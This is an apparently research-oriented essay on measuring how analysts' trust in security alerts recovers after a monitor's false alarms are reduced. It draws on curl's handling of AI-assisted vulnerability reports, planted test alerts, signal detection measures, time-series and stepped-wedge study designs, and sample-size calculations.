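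HackerOne's own figures seem to give less support to the explanation that better tools raised the quality of reports. According to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026), submissions across the platform were 76% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, while the valid share stayed at about 25%. If quality had improved everywhere, that share should have risen. But comparing one March with the next would miss a fall and recovery in between, and curl's April figure was also close to its level two years earlier.

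Better tools are probably the main reason, because they explain why the reports became more accurate and more numerous at the same time. Ending payments may have helped by driving away some people who sent fabricated reports. Neither explanation is certain, and curl's figures alone are not enough to choose between them.

### Why the maintainers noticed

The maintainers kept reading reports, so they found out that the reports had improved. People often advised Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that this would leave users exposed to real flaws, and that some maintainers had contracts to keep curl secure. Dismissing a real vulnerability wouldn't have saved much work either, since another body could add it to the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities on appeal. An analyst who is free to leave alerts unopened lacks these reasons to keep reading,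 and so isn't protected from the observation trap in the same way.

Even so, the confirmed rate alone would have been a slow signal. In 28 reports, about a month's worth in April, the team could expect one or two real vulnerabilities at the old rate of 5% and about four at the new rate. Even at the old rate, four or more would turn up by chance about one time in 20. Other signs were much quicker. A report that names a function curl doesn't contain is obviously false, and the team would have noticed within weeks that such reports had stopped arriving.

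Maintainers could easily have started rejecting every report that looked AI-written. They had learned to recognise AI-written text by its politeness, perfect English and bulleted lists, and Stenberg predicted in early 2024 that projects might learn to dismiss reports on such signs. In 2025 this filter would have removed many worthless reports. By October 2026, Stenberg wrote, every one of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent, so the same filter would have hidden nearly all of the real vulnerabilities. It would also have hidden the evidence that it no longer worked, as the exclusions in SigmaHQ do.

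The recovery in trust is much less clear than the recovery in precision. Nobody surveyed the curl team, and Stenberg's posts record the views of one person who often gives talks on the subject. His tone closely followed the quality of the reports. By October he declined to use the word "slop", and his slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe the reports as "Accurate often enough". But he had never lost faith in the AI tools themselves; he distrusted people who passed on AI output without checking it. At the same conference where he spoke of terror reporting, he said AI tools had helped him find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed.

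Stenberg also trusted particular sources. The security company Aisle had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl with its AI tools over about a year, part of which overlapped with the worst of the slop. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), he described "nothing but positive experiences" with the company. Lee and See call such selective trust functional specificity. Because of it, a single question about trust in AI reports would have missed most of what Stenberg believed.

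His forecasts are a rough check on those beliefs. In April he expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in late May the project's estimate was 55. By mid-September it had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting. So he underestimated the number even though he had noticed the improvement. The forecasts depend on the volume of reports as well as their precision, but few other cases include dated predictions of how many warnings will prove true.

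### Older tools that flag suspect code

Software developers were losing patience with automated warnings long before AI wrote them. Static analysis tools flag likely mistakes in source code without running it. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues (2010) described their experience selling such a tool through their company, Coverity. They reported that people started to ignore the tool once more than about 30% of its reports were false, and that the first few reports mattered far more than later ones. Developers who distrusted the tool also dismissed complicated but real bugs as false positives, which lowered their trust further.

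This extends the observation trap, because a person who opens every warning can still fail to learn that the tool is good if they mistake true warnings for false ones. The evidence is a vendor's recollection of many customers rather than a measurement, and a vendor hears most from customers who complain. Coverity responded by aiming for fewer than 20% false positives, even if that meant missing bugs.

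According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018), developers at Google can mark a warning as not useful. If they do so for more than 10% of a check's warnings, the team that runs the system switches the check off until its author improves it. Google counts any warning that a developer chooses not to act on as an "effective false positive", even when the tool is technically right. Switching off a bad check limits developers' exposure to it, so there is less trust to regain. If Google published how developers responded to a check before it was switched off and after it came back, the data would provide a natural test of recovery.

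curl's experience supports the idea of an effective false positive. Of the 45 findings in the scanner's first batch, 41 identified a real problem, a rate that would have delighted Coverity. Stenberg still wondered whether to leave the programme, because most of the problems were ones that no user would ever meet.

The 30% limit fits curl's experience less well. About 85% of the reports curl received in spring 2026 were not vulnerabilities, yet the team read every report. Low precision is worth tolerating here because a missed vulnerability in software with billions of installations could do serious harm, whereas most static analysis warnings concern much smaller risks. A poor first impression was not permanent either, since curl enrolled with Anthropic's scanner about five months after rejecting four of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos had reported.

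AI tools have also changed the step where Coverity's customers went wrong. Stenberg finds that their explanations of a flaw are better than those of older analysers, though far too long, and they often supply a small program that triggers it. A maintainer who doubts such a report can run the program and watch curl fail. That makes a real bug much harder to dismiss as a false positive, but it doesn't settle whether the bug is a vulnerability. The curl team still disagrees with the tools' reports most on that question.

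## How recovery could be measured over time

curl's records show when the reports improved, but the only guide to what the maintainers thought of them is one developer's posts. To measure recovery properly, a researcher would follow the same analysts from well before a fix until long after it, and record both what they believed about the alerts and what they did with them. Suppose the analyst's SOC agrees to this. The engineer's new rules will go live on a known date, the ticketing system already logs every click, and the researcher has about a year.

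### What to record

Four measures of behaviour can come straight from the logs.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Share opened | Alerts opened within a day, divided by alerts received | Time available |
| Time to first look | Minutes from the alert to its first opening | Shift patterns, length of the queue |
| Depth of investigation | Log searches made before the verdict | Difficulty of the alert, better tools |
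| Dismissals without inspection | Alerts closed unopened, divided by alerts received | Bulk closing of duplicates |

All four measures should cover only the types of alert that both the old and the new rules raise, to avoid the problem with the drug alerts that a children's hospital retired. If the researcher averages time to first look over only the alerts that were opened, an analyst who ignores all but the most urgent alerts will appear very fast. Survival analysis, which Dhananjeyan and Kumaran applied to exclusions, avoids this problem.

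Two short questions a week are probably enough to track the analyst's beliefs. One could ask how much they trust the monitor's alerts, on a slider from 0 to 100, and the other how many of its next 20 alerts they expect to be real. The second answer can be compared directly with the monitor's precision. For example, an analyst who expected four real alerts was too pessimistic if ten turned out to be real. Trust ratings rarely allow this comparison. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers and found that most measured calibration by whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one, which they can do while trusting both far too much.

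Longer questionnaires are more dependable than a single slider, but people are unlikely to want to fill one in every week. The most common in the review was the Trust in Automation Scale by Jian and colleagues, which 16 of the papers used. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* used a slider after each of its 40 trials, then a 12-item version of that scale and an eight-item one at the end. A SOC study could use the long scale at the start, just before the fix and at the end. Analysts could also complete the Human-Computer Trust Scale once, at the start. It measures a person's general propensity to trust technology, which might explain why some analysts' trust recovers faster. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) offers a guideline for interpreting its scores.

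Less frequent trust ratings capture less detail. Guo and Yang's model of trust had a typical error of 0.059, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it received a new rating every two trials, and 0.085 when it received one every 25. For an analyst who receives fifty alerts a day, weekly ratings would be about 250 alerts apart, so the researcher might ask for a rating daily for the first fortnight after the fix and use the logs to fill in the rest.

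A few published studies show that repeated measurement can capture both the loss of trust and its recovery. In the driving experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, eight ratings per drive were enough to show trust falling and recovering within minutes. *When Robots Say No* (2025) tracked 38 people's trust in a robot through a breach of trust and afterwards. At the last rating, the 19 who had heard an explanation averaged 7.89, almost as high as before the breach, while the others averaged 6.21. A single questionnaire at the end would have shown that the groups differed, but not that trust in one group had nearly returned to its earlier level.

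In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) measured trust through behaviour. They asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. They checked less and less as the robot kept working. Checking meant giving something up, as opening an alert does, but here it was a sign of distrust rather than trust. Because the four weeks were imaginary, participants had no time to forget anything or to hear from colleagues.

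Fewer studies follow people at work over several weeks. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session. One exception it describes is a field study by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time despite recognising its imperfections. This study is probably the nearest model for a SOC, although the professionals were forming trust rather than regaining it.

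### Test alerts with known answers

Logs show which alerts an analyst left unopened, but not which of those were real. A researcher can address this by planting events and knowing in advance which ones should trigger an alert.

*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents a free tool for testing SOC analysts with simulated attacks. The tool assembles an attack from recorded network traffic, changes the addresses to match the organisation's own machines, and plays the traffic into the SOC's sensors. The SOC's usual software then raises the same alerts it would for a real attack, and the tool compares the analysts' report with the known details of the simulated one.

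The researchers tested the method on 63 small groups of students, who spent 50 minutes looking for two planted attacks. About half the groups used the default detection rules. For the rest, the researchers had switched off 14% of the active rules, which flagged activity the university allowed, such as the use of chat software. Neither attack triggered any of those rules. One attack set off several high-priority alerts, and groups found it about equally often under both conditions. The other set off exactly one, and the odds of finding it were about three times as high with the reduced rules. The students had no history with either set of rules, and so no lost trust to regain. Removing useless alerts can therefore improve detection by itself, and a study of recovery has to separate that effect from the effect of trust.

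A recovery study also needs harmless test events, because an analyst who escalates everything will catch every planted attack. Each test event must trigger an alert under both the old and the new rules. For example, if the engineer's fix was to exclude the backup server, a replay of the nightly backup wouldn't trigger an alert under the new rules. If the set of test events stays the same, a change in how analysts respond to them can't be explained by a change in the mix of alerts.

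Signal detection theory turns the results into two numbers. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains it, a person says yes when the evidence passes a level they have set, called the criterion, and they can move that level to suit the payoffs. Sensitivity is how well they can tell the two kinds of event apart. If H is the share of true test alerts that analysts escalate and F is the share of false ones, then

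sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher criterion means more reluctance to act. Suppose analysts escalate 50% of true test alerts before the fix and 74% afterwards. The false test alerts show what has changed.

| | True test alerts escalated | False test alerts escalated | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
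|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| After, if analysts are readier to act | 74% | 26% | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| After, if analysts are better at telling true from false | 74% | 3% | 2.52 | 0.62 |

A recovery of trust should look like the middle row. The bottom row looks more like the effect of training or a better search tool.

The calculation of d′ goes wrong if the researcher treats unopened alerts as ones the analyst judged false. Suppose an analyst opens 40% of alerts at random, then escalates 90% of the true ones they open and 10% of the false ones. Over all the test alerts, they escalate 36% of the true ones and 4% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of 1.39. If they later open 80% but judge them exactly as before, d′ rises to 1.99, even though their judgement hasn't improved. The researcher should therefore analyse the opening rate separately and calculate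 d′ only from opened alerts, where it is 2.56 both times.

Small samples can also make z infinite, as when an analyst escalates none of 20 false test alerts and so has an F of zero. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* uses a log-linear correction, which adds half an event to each count and one to each total, so that 0 out of 20 becomes 0.5 out of 21. Researchers can also calculate both measures for each block of time and fit a model that allows for differences between people, as *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* did.

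Planted attacks can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, so making targets more common makes people readier to act. One true and one false test alert per week would do little harm, raising precision from 5% to 5.4% for an analyst who receives 250 alerts a week. A pair every workday would raise it to 6.7%. With only two test alerts a week, the researcher has to combine results from many analysts.

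### Is it fair to plant them?

Airports already test their staff this way. Threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and screeners find out afterwards whether they caught them. At the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners caught 88% of them. But 34% of the images looked unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of the images of bags. Similarly, analysts who can recognise test alerts may open those and keep ignoring the rest.

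At many airports, screeners who miss too many test images must retrain and pass an exam before they return to work. A SOC that did this would measure how analysts behave when their jobs are at stake. The researcher should promise analysts that managers will never see individual results, and refuse any manager who asks for them.

Immediate feedback would also spoil the measurement, because analysts would learn about the monitor from it and could escape the observation trap. Feedback might even backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study of 14,773 employees at one company, found that those who saw an optional training page after falling for a fake phishing email became more likely to fall for later ones, possibly because the page gave them a false sense of security. In a SOC, the researcher could save all feedback for the end, or give it to a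 randomly chosen half of the analysts to measure its effect.

The phishing studies differed in how much they told employees. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), the company notified its employees that simulated attacks were part of their training, and its data protection officer reviewed the study. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), the researchers obtained a waiver of informed consent and did not announce the study, because they expected people to behave differently if they knew about it. The paper acknowledges that fake emails interrupt work and can embarrass those who fall for them, but argues that employees already knew the company ran such tests.

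That argument is weaker for a SOC that has never used test alerts. A SOC also has few enough analysts for the researcher to ask each one for consent. It seems fairer to tell them that some alerts over the next year will be tests, without saying which or when, and to let them refuse. Telling them makes the study somewhat less realistic, and an analyst might then dismiss a real intrusion as a test. So somebody on every shift should know which alerts are planted, be able to stop an escalation before a colleague disconnects a server, and suspend the tests during a real incident.

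### A fix on a known date

The simplest design for a single SOC is an interrupted time series. The researcher measures the share of alerts opened each week, estimates the trend before the fix, and compares what happened afterwards with what that trend would have predicted. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate the method with 59 months of Italian hospital records, in which admissions for acute heart problems fell by 11% after a ban on smoking in public places. The standard equation is

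Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

where Y is the share opened, T is the number of weeks since the fix (negative before it), and X is 0 before the fix and 1 after it. β₀ is the level just before the fix and β₁ is the weekly trend that was already under way. β₂ is the immediate jump and β₃ is the change in the weekly trend. Counting T from the fix matters, because if T started at the beginning of the study, β₂ would describe a jump at a time when nothing happened.

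Suppose analysts were opening 40% of alerts when the fix was introduced, and the share was already rising by 0.1 percentage points a week. If β₂ is 4 points and β₃ is 0.5 points a week, they will be opening 51.2% after 12 weeks. Without the fix they would have been opening 41.2%, so the fix added 10 points. Subtracting the share on the day of the fix from the share at week 12 would give 11.2 points, which includes the 1.2 points from the existing trend.

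The shape of the change is evidence about how people learn. Under the learning models, there should be a jump if people believe an announcement and a steady climb if they learn gradually. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to choose the expected shape before they see the results, since trying several shapes makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect. A straight line can describe only the early part of a recovery, because the share of alerts opened can't exceed 100%.

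*The performance of interrupted time series designs* notes that the equation needs at least two measurements on each side of the change, but two are only just enough to draw a line. Six months of weekly figures on each side would be more sensible. The researcher would also need to allow for holidays and for the tendency of neighbouring weeks to have similar figures.

This design accounts for slow changes, such as a team gradually gaining experience, because they are part of the earlier trend. It also reduces the effect of the team knowing it is being studied. If the SOC has kept logs for years, the baseline can come from a time when nobody expected a researcher to read them. To limit this effect after the fix, the researcher can start the ratings and test alerts several months before the rules change, so that their novelty has worn off by then.

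Staff turnover can make trust appear to recover when it hasn't. Suppose five analysts open 20% of alerts and five open 60%, for an average of 40%. If two of the sceptics resign and their replacements open 60%, the average rises to 48% although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each analyst only with their own past and by checking whether those who left were more sceptical than those who stayed.

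The effect of the fix is still hard to separate from that of anything else that happens in the same week, as curl's simultaneous changes showed. One remedy is to track a second, unrepaired monitor that the same analysts use. If a new shift pattern gave everyone more time, responses to both monitors should improve. But the comparison is imperfect, because a fix that removes hundreds of false alerts also gives analysts more time for the second monitor's alerts.

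### Teams that get the fix at different times

A company with several SOC teams can get better evidence by giving them the fix on different dates, in random order, which is called a stepped-wedge trial. *Impact of a transition nurse program* describes a hospital trial that began with two months of no changes, then introduced a new service at one of six sites every two months, for 14 months in all. If six SOC teams followed that timetable, a frightening news story in month five would reach every team, but only two would have the fix, so the researcher could separate the effect of the news from the effect of the fix. Teams still waiting for the fix would also know that a researcher was watching, so being watched couldn't by itself explain a difference between the teams.

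It makes sense to randomise teams rather than individual analysts, because analysts on one team talk to each other and usually share a queue. In *TIP* (2023), a mathematical model of trust in teams of people and robots, people update their trust from teammates' reports as well as their own experience. An analyst who still had the old rules could therefore start to regain trust because a colleague praised the new ones.

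More teams have the fix as the trial goes on, so its effect is mixed up with the passage of time. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* calls it crucial to include time in the analysis for this reason. The traditional analysis also assumes that an intervention has its full effect at once and keeps it, which a study of recovery can't assume. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2025), in *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary*, warn that this assumption can produce severely misleading estimates when the effect depends on how long the intervention has been in place.

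The alternative is to estimate a separate effect for each length of time since the fix, but this takes a larger sample. In *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026) calculated that the sample commonly has to be 1.5 to 3 times as large, and often larger still. They also found that stepped-wedge trials measure short-term effects much better than long-term ones. In the six-team example, only one team would have had the new rules for a year by the end, and no team would still have the old ones to compare it with.

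For recovery over a year, Kenny and colleagues' results favour a simpler design, in which half of the teams get the fix at the start and half get it at the end. Its drawback is that half of the teams must wait a year for the fix. If the company insists on a staggered rollout, more measurement before the first fix will improve precision considerably, while extra months at the end will add little. *Sample Size Calculations for Stepped Wedge Designs* describes free software for the calculations.

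### Separating precision, volume and news

A factorial trial can separate the effects of higher precision, fewer alerts and an announcement, which none of these designs can do. After everyone has used unreliable alerts for a while, the researcher randomly assigns each person to high or low precision, many or few alerts, and an announcement or none, which makes eight groups.

The trial can use small groups because every comparison includes all the participants. With 160 people in eight groups of 20, the researcher can compare the 80 who have high precision with the 80 who have low precision, then divide the same 160 by volume and by announcement. If volume matters and precision doesn't, workload was the explanation. The researcher can also examine how the factors combine. For example, if an announcement helps for a day when precision is low but for a month when it is high, it has drawn people's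 attention to the evidence of precision but is not a substitute for that evidence.

Precision and volume can't be completely independent, because together they determine the number of true alerts. If people see 20 or 50 alerts per session, and 10% or 50% of them are true, the number of true alerts ranges from 2 to 25. True alerts usually take longer to deal with, as curl's maintainers discovered, so the researcher should record how long the work takes as well as the number of alerts.

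A working security operations center (SOC) is poorly suited to the full version, because someone would have to announce an improvement that hadn't happened. The company could leave out the two groups that combine an announcement with low precision. A simulation can include them, as long as the researcher tells participants the truth afterwards.

*Cry Wolf: Toward an Experimentation Platform and Dataset* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes a suitable simulation, a free web application in which participants judge alerts about accounts that log in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. Participants see details such as failed logins, the type of internet provider and the probability that the user was on a virtual private network, along with a written guide to interpreting them. The application records when participants view each alert and when they decide whether to escalate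 it.

In the first experiment on the platform, 51 people judged 50 alerts each. Half of the alerts were false for 25 of the participants, and 86% were false for the other 26. Both groups judged about three quarters of the alerts correctly on average. The median time for all 50 alerts was 15.6 minutes, or about 19 seconds per alert. Each person saw only one level of precision, so the experiment did not test recovery.

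The platform would need some changes to measure recovery. Having the same people judge 50 alerts at the lower precision and then 50 at the higher would require 32 true alerts and 68 false ones, but the published collection has only 30 true and 43 false. Participants would also need permission to leave alerts unopened and other worthwhile work to do, or they would have no reason to ignore an alert. They can already leave and resume, so a researcher could spread the work over several weeks at 15 minutes a day. This would be good preparation for a field study, although it can't reproduce a year of false alerts at work.

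### From clicks to learning rates

Weekly averages show whether a team recovered. To find out how individual analysts learned, the researcher needs a model of each decision. Let E be an analyst's estimate of precision, which follows the delta rule but with separate rates for true and false alerts. After each alert the analyst inspects,

if the alert was true, E rises by g × (1 − E)

if the alert was false, E falls by h × E

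and E stays the same when the analyst leaves an alert unopened. The chance of opening the next alert then depends on E and on Q, the number of alerts waiting:

log-odds of opening = a + bE − wQ

Here g and h are the two learning rates, a is the analyst's general readiness to open alerts, and b is how strongly the estimate affects behaviour. Without the queue term, which has weight w, a quiet week could look like a recovery of trust.

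*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) also estimated different coefficients for a robot's successes and failures, and found that a failure seemed to lower trust more when trust was high. The equations above have the same property, since a false alert lowers E by a fixed fraction of its current value.

The model is multilevel. Each analyst has their own g, h, a and b, but the researcher assumes that these vary around a group average and estimates the average and the spread together. The learning rates for an analyst who has opened 1,000 alerts depend almost entirely on that analyst's own record, while those for an analyst who has opened 12 depend mostly on the group. The analysts who ignore the most alerts are the most important to measure, and without the group data their estimates would be the most erratic.

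Suppose that g is 0.04 and h is 0.06, so that false alerts count for more. At 5% precision, E settles at about 3%. Once half of the alerts are true, E rises towards 40%, and the average remaining gap shrinks by 5% with each inspected alert. Recovery time could be the number of inspected alerts needed to close 90% of the gap between the low point and the new settled level, which is 45 in this example. An analyst who opens one alert in ten would have to receive 450 alerts to inspect 45. That takes nine working days at 50 alerts a day, but 90 if the fix has cut the volume to five a day. A study should report recovery time in both alerts and days.

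Completeness should be measured separately from speed, because an analyst may settle quickly at a low rate of opening alerts. If experienced analysts opened 20% of alerts during the bad period and settle at 56% after the fix, while analysts hired since the fix open 80% of the same alerts, the recovery is (56 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 60% complete. Analysts who are still ignoring every alert when the study ends should stay in the data, with their recovery time recorded as longer than the study.

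Guo and Yang's model assumes that people learn at once whether the system was right, which they list as a limitation. An analyst in a SOC may not know for hours, so E should change when the verdict comes in, not when the analyst opens the alert. The researcher should also fit a rival model, such as the one Strickland and colleagues tested, in which analysts suddenly decide that the monitor has changed, and see which model better predicts decisions that neither was fitted to.

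### How many analysts

Suppose the fix raises the share of alerts opened from 40% to 50%, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If every alert were an independent piece of evidence, each of two groups would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1²

which is about 385 alerts. A busy analyst receives that many in eight days.

But an analyst's decisions are not independent, because some analysts open nearly every alert and others hardly any. The within-analyst correlation measures how alike the same analyst's decisions are. If it is 0.1 and each analyst contributes 40 alerts, the researcher must multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1 = 4.9. Each group then needs about 1,890 alerts, from about 47 analysts.

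The researcher needs more analysts, because collecting more alerts from each one hardly helps. With 400 alerts each instead of 40, the study would still need about 39 analysts per group, and no number of alerts per analyst could bring that below about 38.

Comparing each analyst's behavior before and after the fix helps much more, because someone who habitually opens nearly every alert does so in both periods, and the effect of that habit cancels out. How much this helps depends on how stable people's habits are. In the table, stability is the correlation between an analyst's underlying tendency to open alerts before and after the fix. The figure of 0.75 comes from Kenny and colleagues, who give it as typical of groups such as hospitals, so it is only a rough guide for individuals.

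| Comparison, with 40 alerts per analyst in each period | Stability of habits | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups, measured only after the fix | Not used | About 47 per group |
| The same analysts before and after | 1 | About 9 |
| The same analysts before and after | 0.75 | About 19 |
| Change in a group with the fix, compared with change in a group without it | 0.75 | About 37 per group |

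The designs in the middle rows need few people, but they have no second group, so they can't rule out that something else changed at the same time and caused the difference. The design in the last row adds a second group to account for such changes, and still needs fewer people than comparing two separate groups measured once.

Even 37 analysts per group is too few if whole teams get the fix together, because teammates pick up each other's habits. With eight analysts per team and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' changes, the study needs 1.7 times as many, or about 62 per group. That means eight teams with the fix and eight without.

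## Why studies that follow analysts over time are rare

A trial with sixteen SOC teams would be very large for this field. Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues (2017), in *Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too*, describe one of the longest efforts to observe analysts at work, which covered five SOCs in four years. Most research on trust in automation has been done outside workplaces.

### How few there are

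The review of trust calibration by Wischnewski and colleagues covers 96 papers, which report 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies. Eight of the laboratory studies recruited experts, and 29 recruited students. In 49 of the papers, each participant experienced only one condition, although tracking how trust develops requires measuring the same people repeatedly. The review excluded qualitative work and studies that did not compare trust with the system's capabilities, so it may have missed some workplace research.

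The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* gives the most useful count for SOCs. Of its 87 core studies, 9 used real SOC alerts or a tool in operation, 65 used public benchmarks or simulated attacks, and 13 had weaker evidence. Four of the nine were by the survey's own authors. These figures describe how realistic the studies were, not how long they lasted. However, 55 of the 87 tested software that screens alerts without any feedback from analysts as it runs, so they had little reason to follow an analyst for a year.

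One of the nine looks more like a missed opportunity. Ban and colleagues built a screening system that cut false positives in a company's logs by 53%, but according to the survey, they did no longitudinal evaluation. If analysts went on to use the shorter list of alerts, their tickets could have shown whether they responded to a larger share of them.

Research on robots has a similar gap. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of human–robot interaction research, found 19 experiments but only four case studies. Esterwood and Robert called research on repairing trust in robots "fragmented and dispersed" in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*.

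Even a study described as longitudinal can be short. In *Missing Pieces* (2024), gig drivers spent seven days within a two-week period using a tool that recommended working hours. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that Lee and Moray's experiment with the pasteurisation plant ran 60 trials over three days. Two weeks might be enough to watch trust recover in an analyst who discounts old experience. That analyst needs to inspect about 30 alerts, and opening five a day would reach 50 in ten working days. The counting analyst needs 348, so the same two weeks would cover only about a seventh of them.

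### Getting inside a SOC

A SOC's alerts show what systems an organisation runs, what its staff do on them and which attacks got through, so organisations rarely share the alerts. Privacy law also covers many of these records.

In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested a way of ranking alerts and had to create or extend six of the eight datasets they used. Only one of their five environments was a company's real network. One of its detection systems produced 15,060 alerts in a single week that included a simulated attack. That is plenty of data for testing a ranking method, but a week is too short to show much change in an analyst's habits.

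The largest public dataset in the 2026 survey comes from Microsoft and holds 1.6 million alerts with analysts' verdicts. It does not include how long each decision took or what the analyst searched for. The survey argues that a realistic dataset would need both, along with information about the organisation and at least six months of coverage. It found no public dataset that provides any of these.

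A researcher who wants more than a dataset has to earn the team's trust. Sundaramurthy and colleagues spent years on interviews and short visits before deciding these were not enough. An anthropologist then trained five computer science students in participant observation, which means studying a group by joining it. The students took jobs in two academic and three corporate SOCs.

They had expected urgent teamwork and clever detective work but found boredom. The first student traced malware infections by matching log entries by hand. Each infection took about ten minutes, there were at least 15 a day, and the student was burned out within weeks. Someone visiting for an afternoon would probably have missed this.

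Joining a team can also depend on one person inside it. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues spent six months in a corporate SOC and, in *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, credit much of their access to an "internal advocate", an employee who introduced them and vouched for them. Soon they could get approvals by mentioning this person's name in an email. They still had to submit a formal proposal before running their own code.

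That company had also split the work with its security vendor, whose staff investigated most cases and passed on only those that needed more expertise or restricted information. Anyone studying how people responded to all the alerts would have needed permission from both organisations. A month after leaving, the researchers followed up with three analysts, two of whom said the tools were still in use.

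### Small teams and moving targets

At one of the SOCs in Sundaramurthy's fieldwork, a single analyst handled all malware incidents. The researchers built a tool that cut a ten-minute search to ten seconds. The manager saw how easy it was to use and told a compliance analyst with no background in this work to start handling incidents too. A comparison of the team before and after would have had one person in the first period and two in the second, one of them inexperienced. The improvement itself led the manager to reorganise the work, so better planning could not have prevented this.

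Analysts also leave, and those who stay may not be typical. Suppose 20 analysts each open 20% of alerts before a fix. A year later, six have left and the other 14 open 60%, so the researcher sees a gain of 40 percentage points. If the six who left were the most worn out and would still have opened 20%, the average gain for the original team would have been 28 points. Comparing each analyst with their own past prevents new recruits from distorting the result, but it does not solve this problem because the leavers have no later record.

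Starting with a larger team helps keep enough people in the study, but it doesn't remove this bias. Researchers can at least ask analysts who leave for a final trust rating.

The alerts also keep changing. Judging by the SigmaHQ record, maintainers change a rule's detection logic roughly 0.4 times a year. At that rate, a SOC running 500 such rules would see nearly 200 changes during a one-year study of a single fix. Attackers adapt too, and Sundaramurthy and colleagues noticed that phishing techniques changed almost every week.

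AI tools may change faster still. The vendor's query builder, for example, came out shortly after Hahn and colleagues began their fieldwork. The developer of an AI assistant could easily replace the model before a year-long study ends. This matters less for research on recovery than for research on a particular product, because the number of true alerts people need to see before they respond again probably depends more on the people than on the software version.

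### Alerts without a known answer

To study calibration, researchers need the monitor's true precision, but a ticketing system records a verdict only for alerts that someone has investigated. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 alerts, 50 of them real. Analysts open the 100 that look most suspicious, and 20 of these are real. The precision calculated from the tickets is 20%, but the true precision is 5%. If the analysts later start opening every alert, the recorded precision will drop to 5%, and the monitor will seem to have got worse even though only the analysts' behavior has changed.

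Verdicts can be wrong too. The 2026 survey warns that tired analysts may build their own biases into the labels they give alerts. If half of the alerts are now real, but an analyst who expects few real ones closes 20 of every 50 real alerts as false, the tickets will show a precision of 30%. An analyst who expects 30% of alerts to be real will then appear perfectly calibrated despite being far too pessimistic, because the mistaken verdicts lowered the recorded precision to match that expectation.

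Planted test alerts avoid both problems because the researcher knows which ones are false positives. But they add to the analysts' work, and the employer must also approve them.

### Whose records are they?

The measures that would show recovery, such as how quickly an analyst opens an alert, also show how hard the analyst seems to be working. Managers in the SOCs that Sundaramurthy and colleagues studied needed figures to justify their budgets, and they asked analysts to close a certain number of tickets a day. An analyst in such a SOC has good reason to worry about where a researcher's data will end up. Refusing to take part could also look bad, so a signed consent form does not prove that the analyst felt free to say no.

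Ticket targets also distort the data. An analyst who has to close 20 tickets a day may open and close alerts quickly without believing any of them. If the manager raises the target to 30 in the month after a fix, the share of alerts opened will go up, and trust will appear to be recovering.

Ethical approval is still possible. *Missing Pieces* obtained it for a two-week trial, and one of the phishing studies obtained a waiver of consent. But gig drivers choose their own hours, which probably made it easier to study them without going through a manager.

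### What researchers do instead

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) postponed a study of 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners because of limited resources and the demands of ethics review. They had designed it to test the display they propose in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, which gives analysts a corrected probability that each alert is real and a recommendation that takes into account how damaging a missed attack can be. The paper describes the 40 participants as planned in some places and as already recruited in others.

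The published results come from simulated analysts who follow a fixed rule. They escalate an alert when the detector gives it at least a 50% chance of being real, and the new display lowers that threshold to about 9%. For one of the two detectors tested, missed attacks fell from 23,693 to 2,286, while false positives rose from 12,959 to 20,396.

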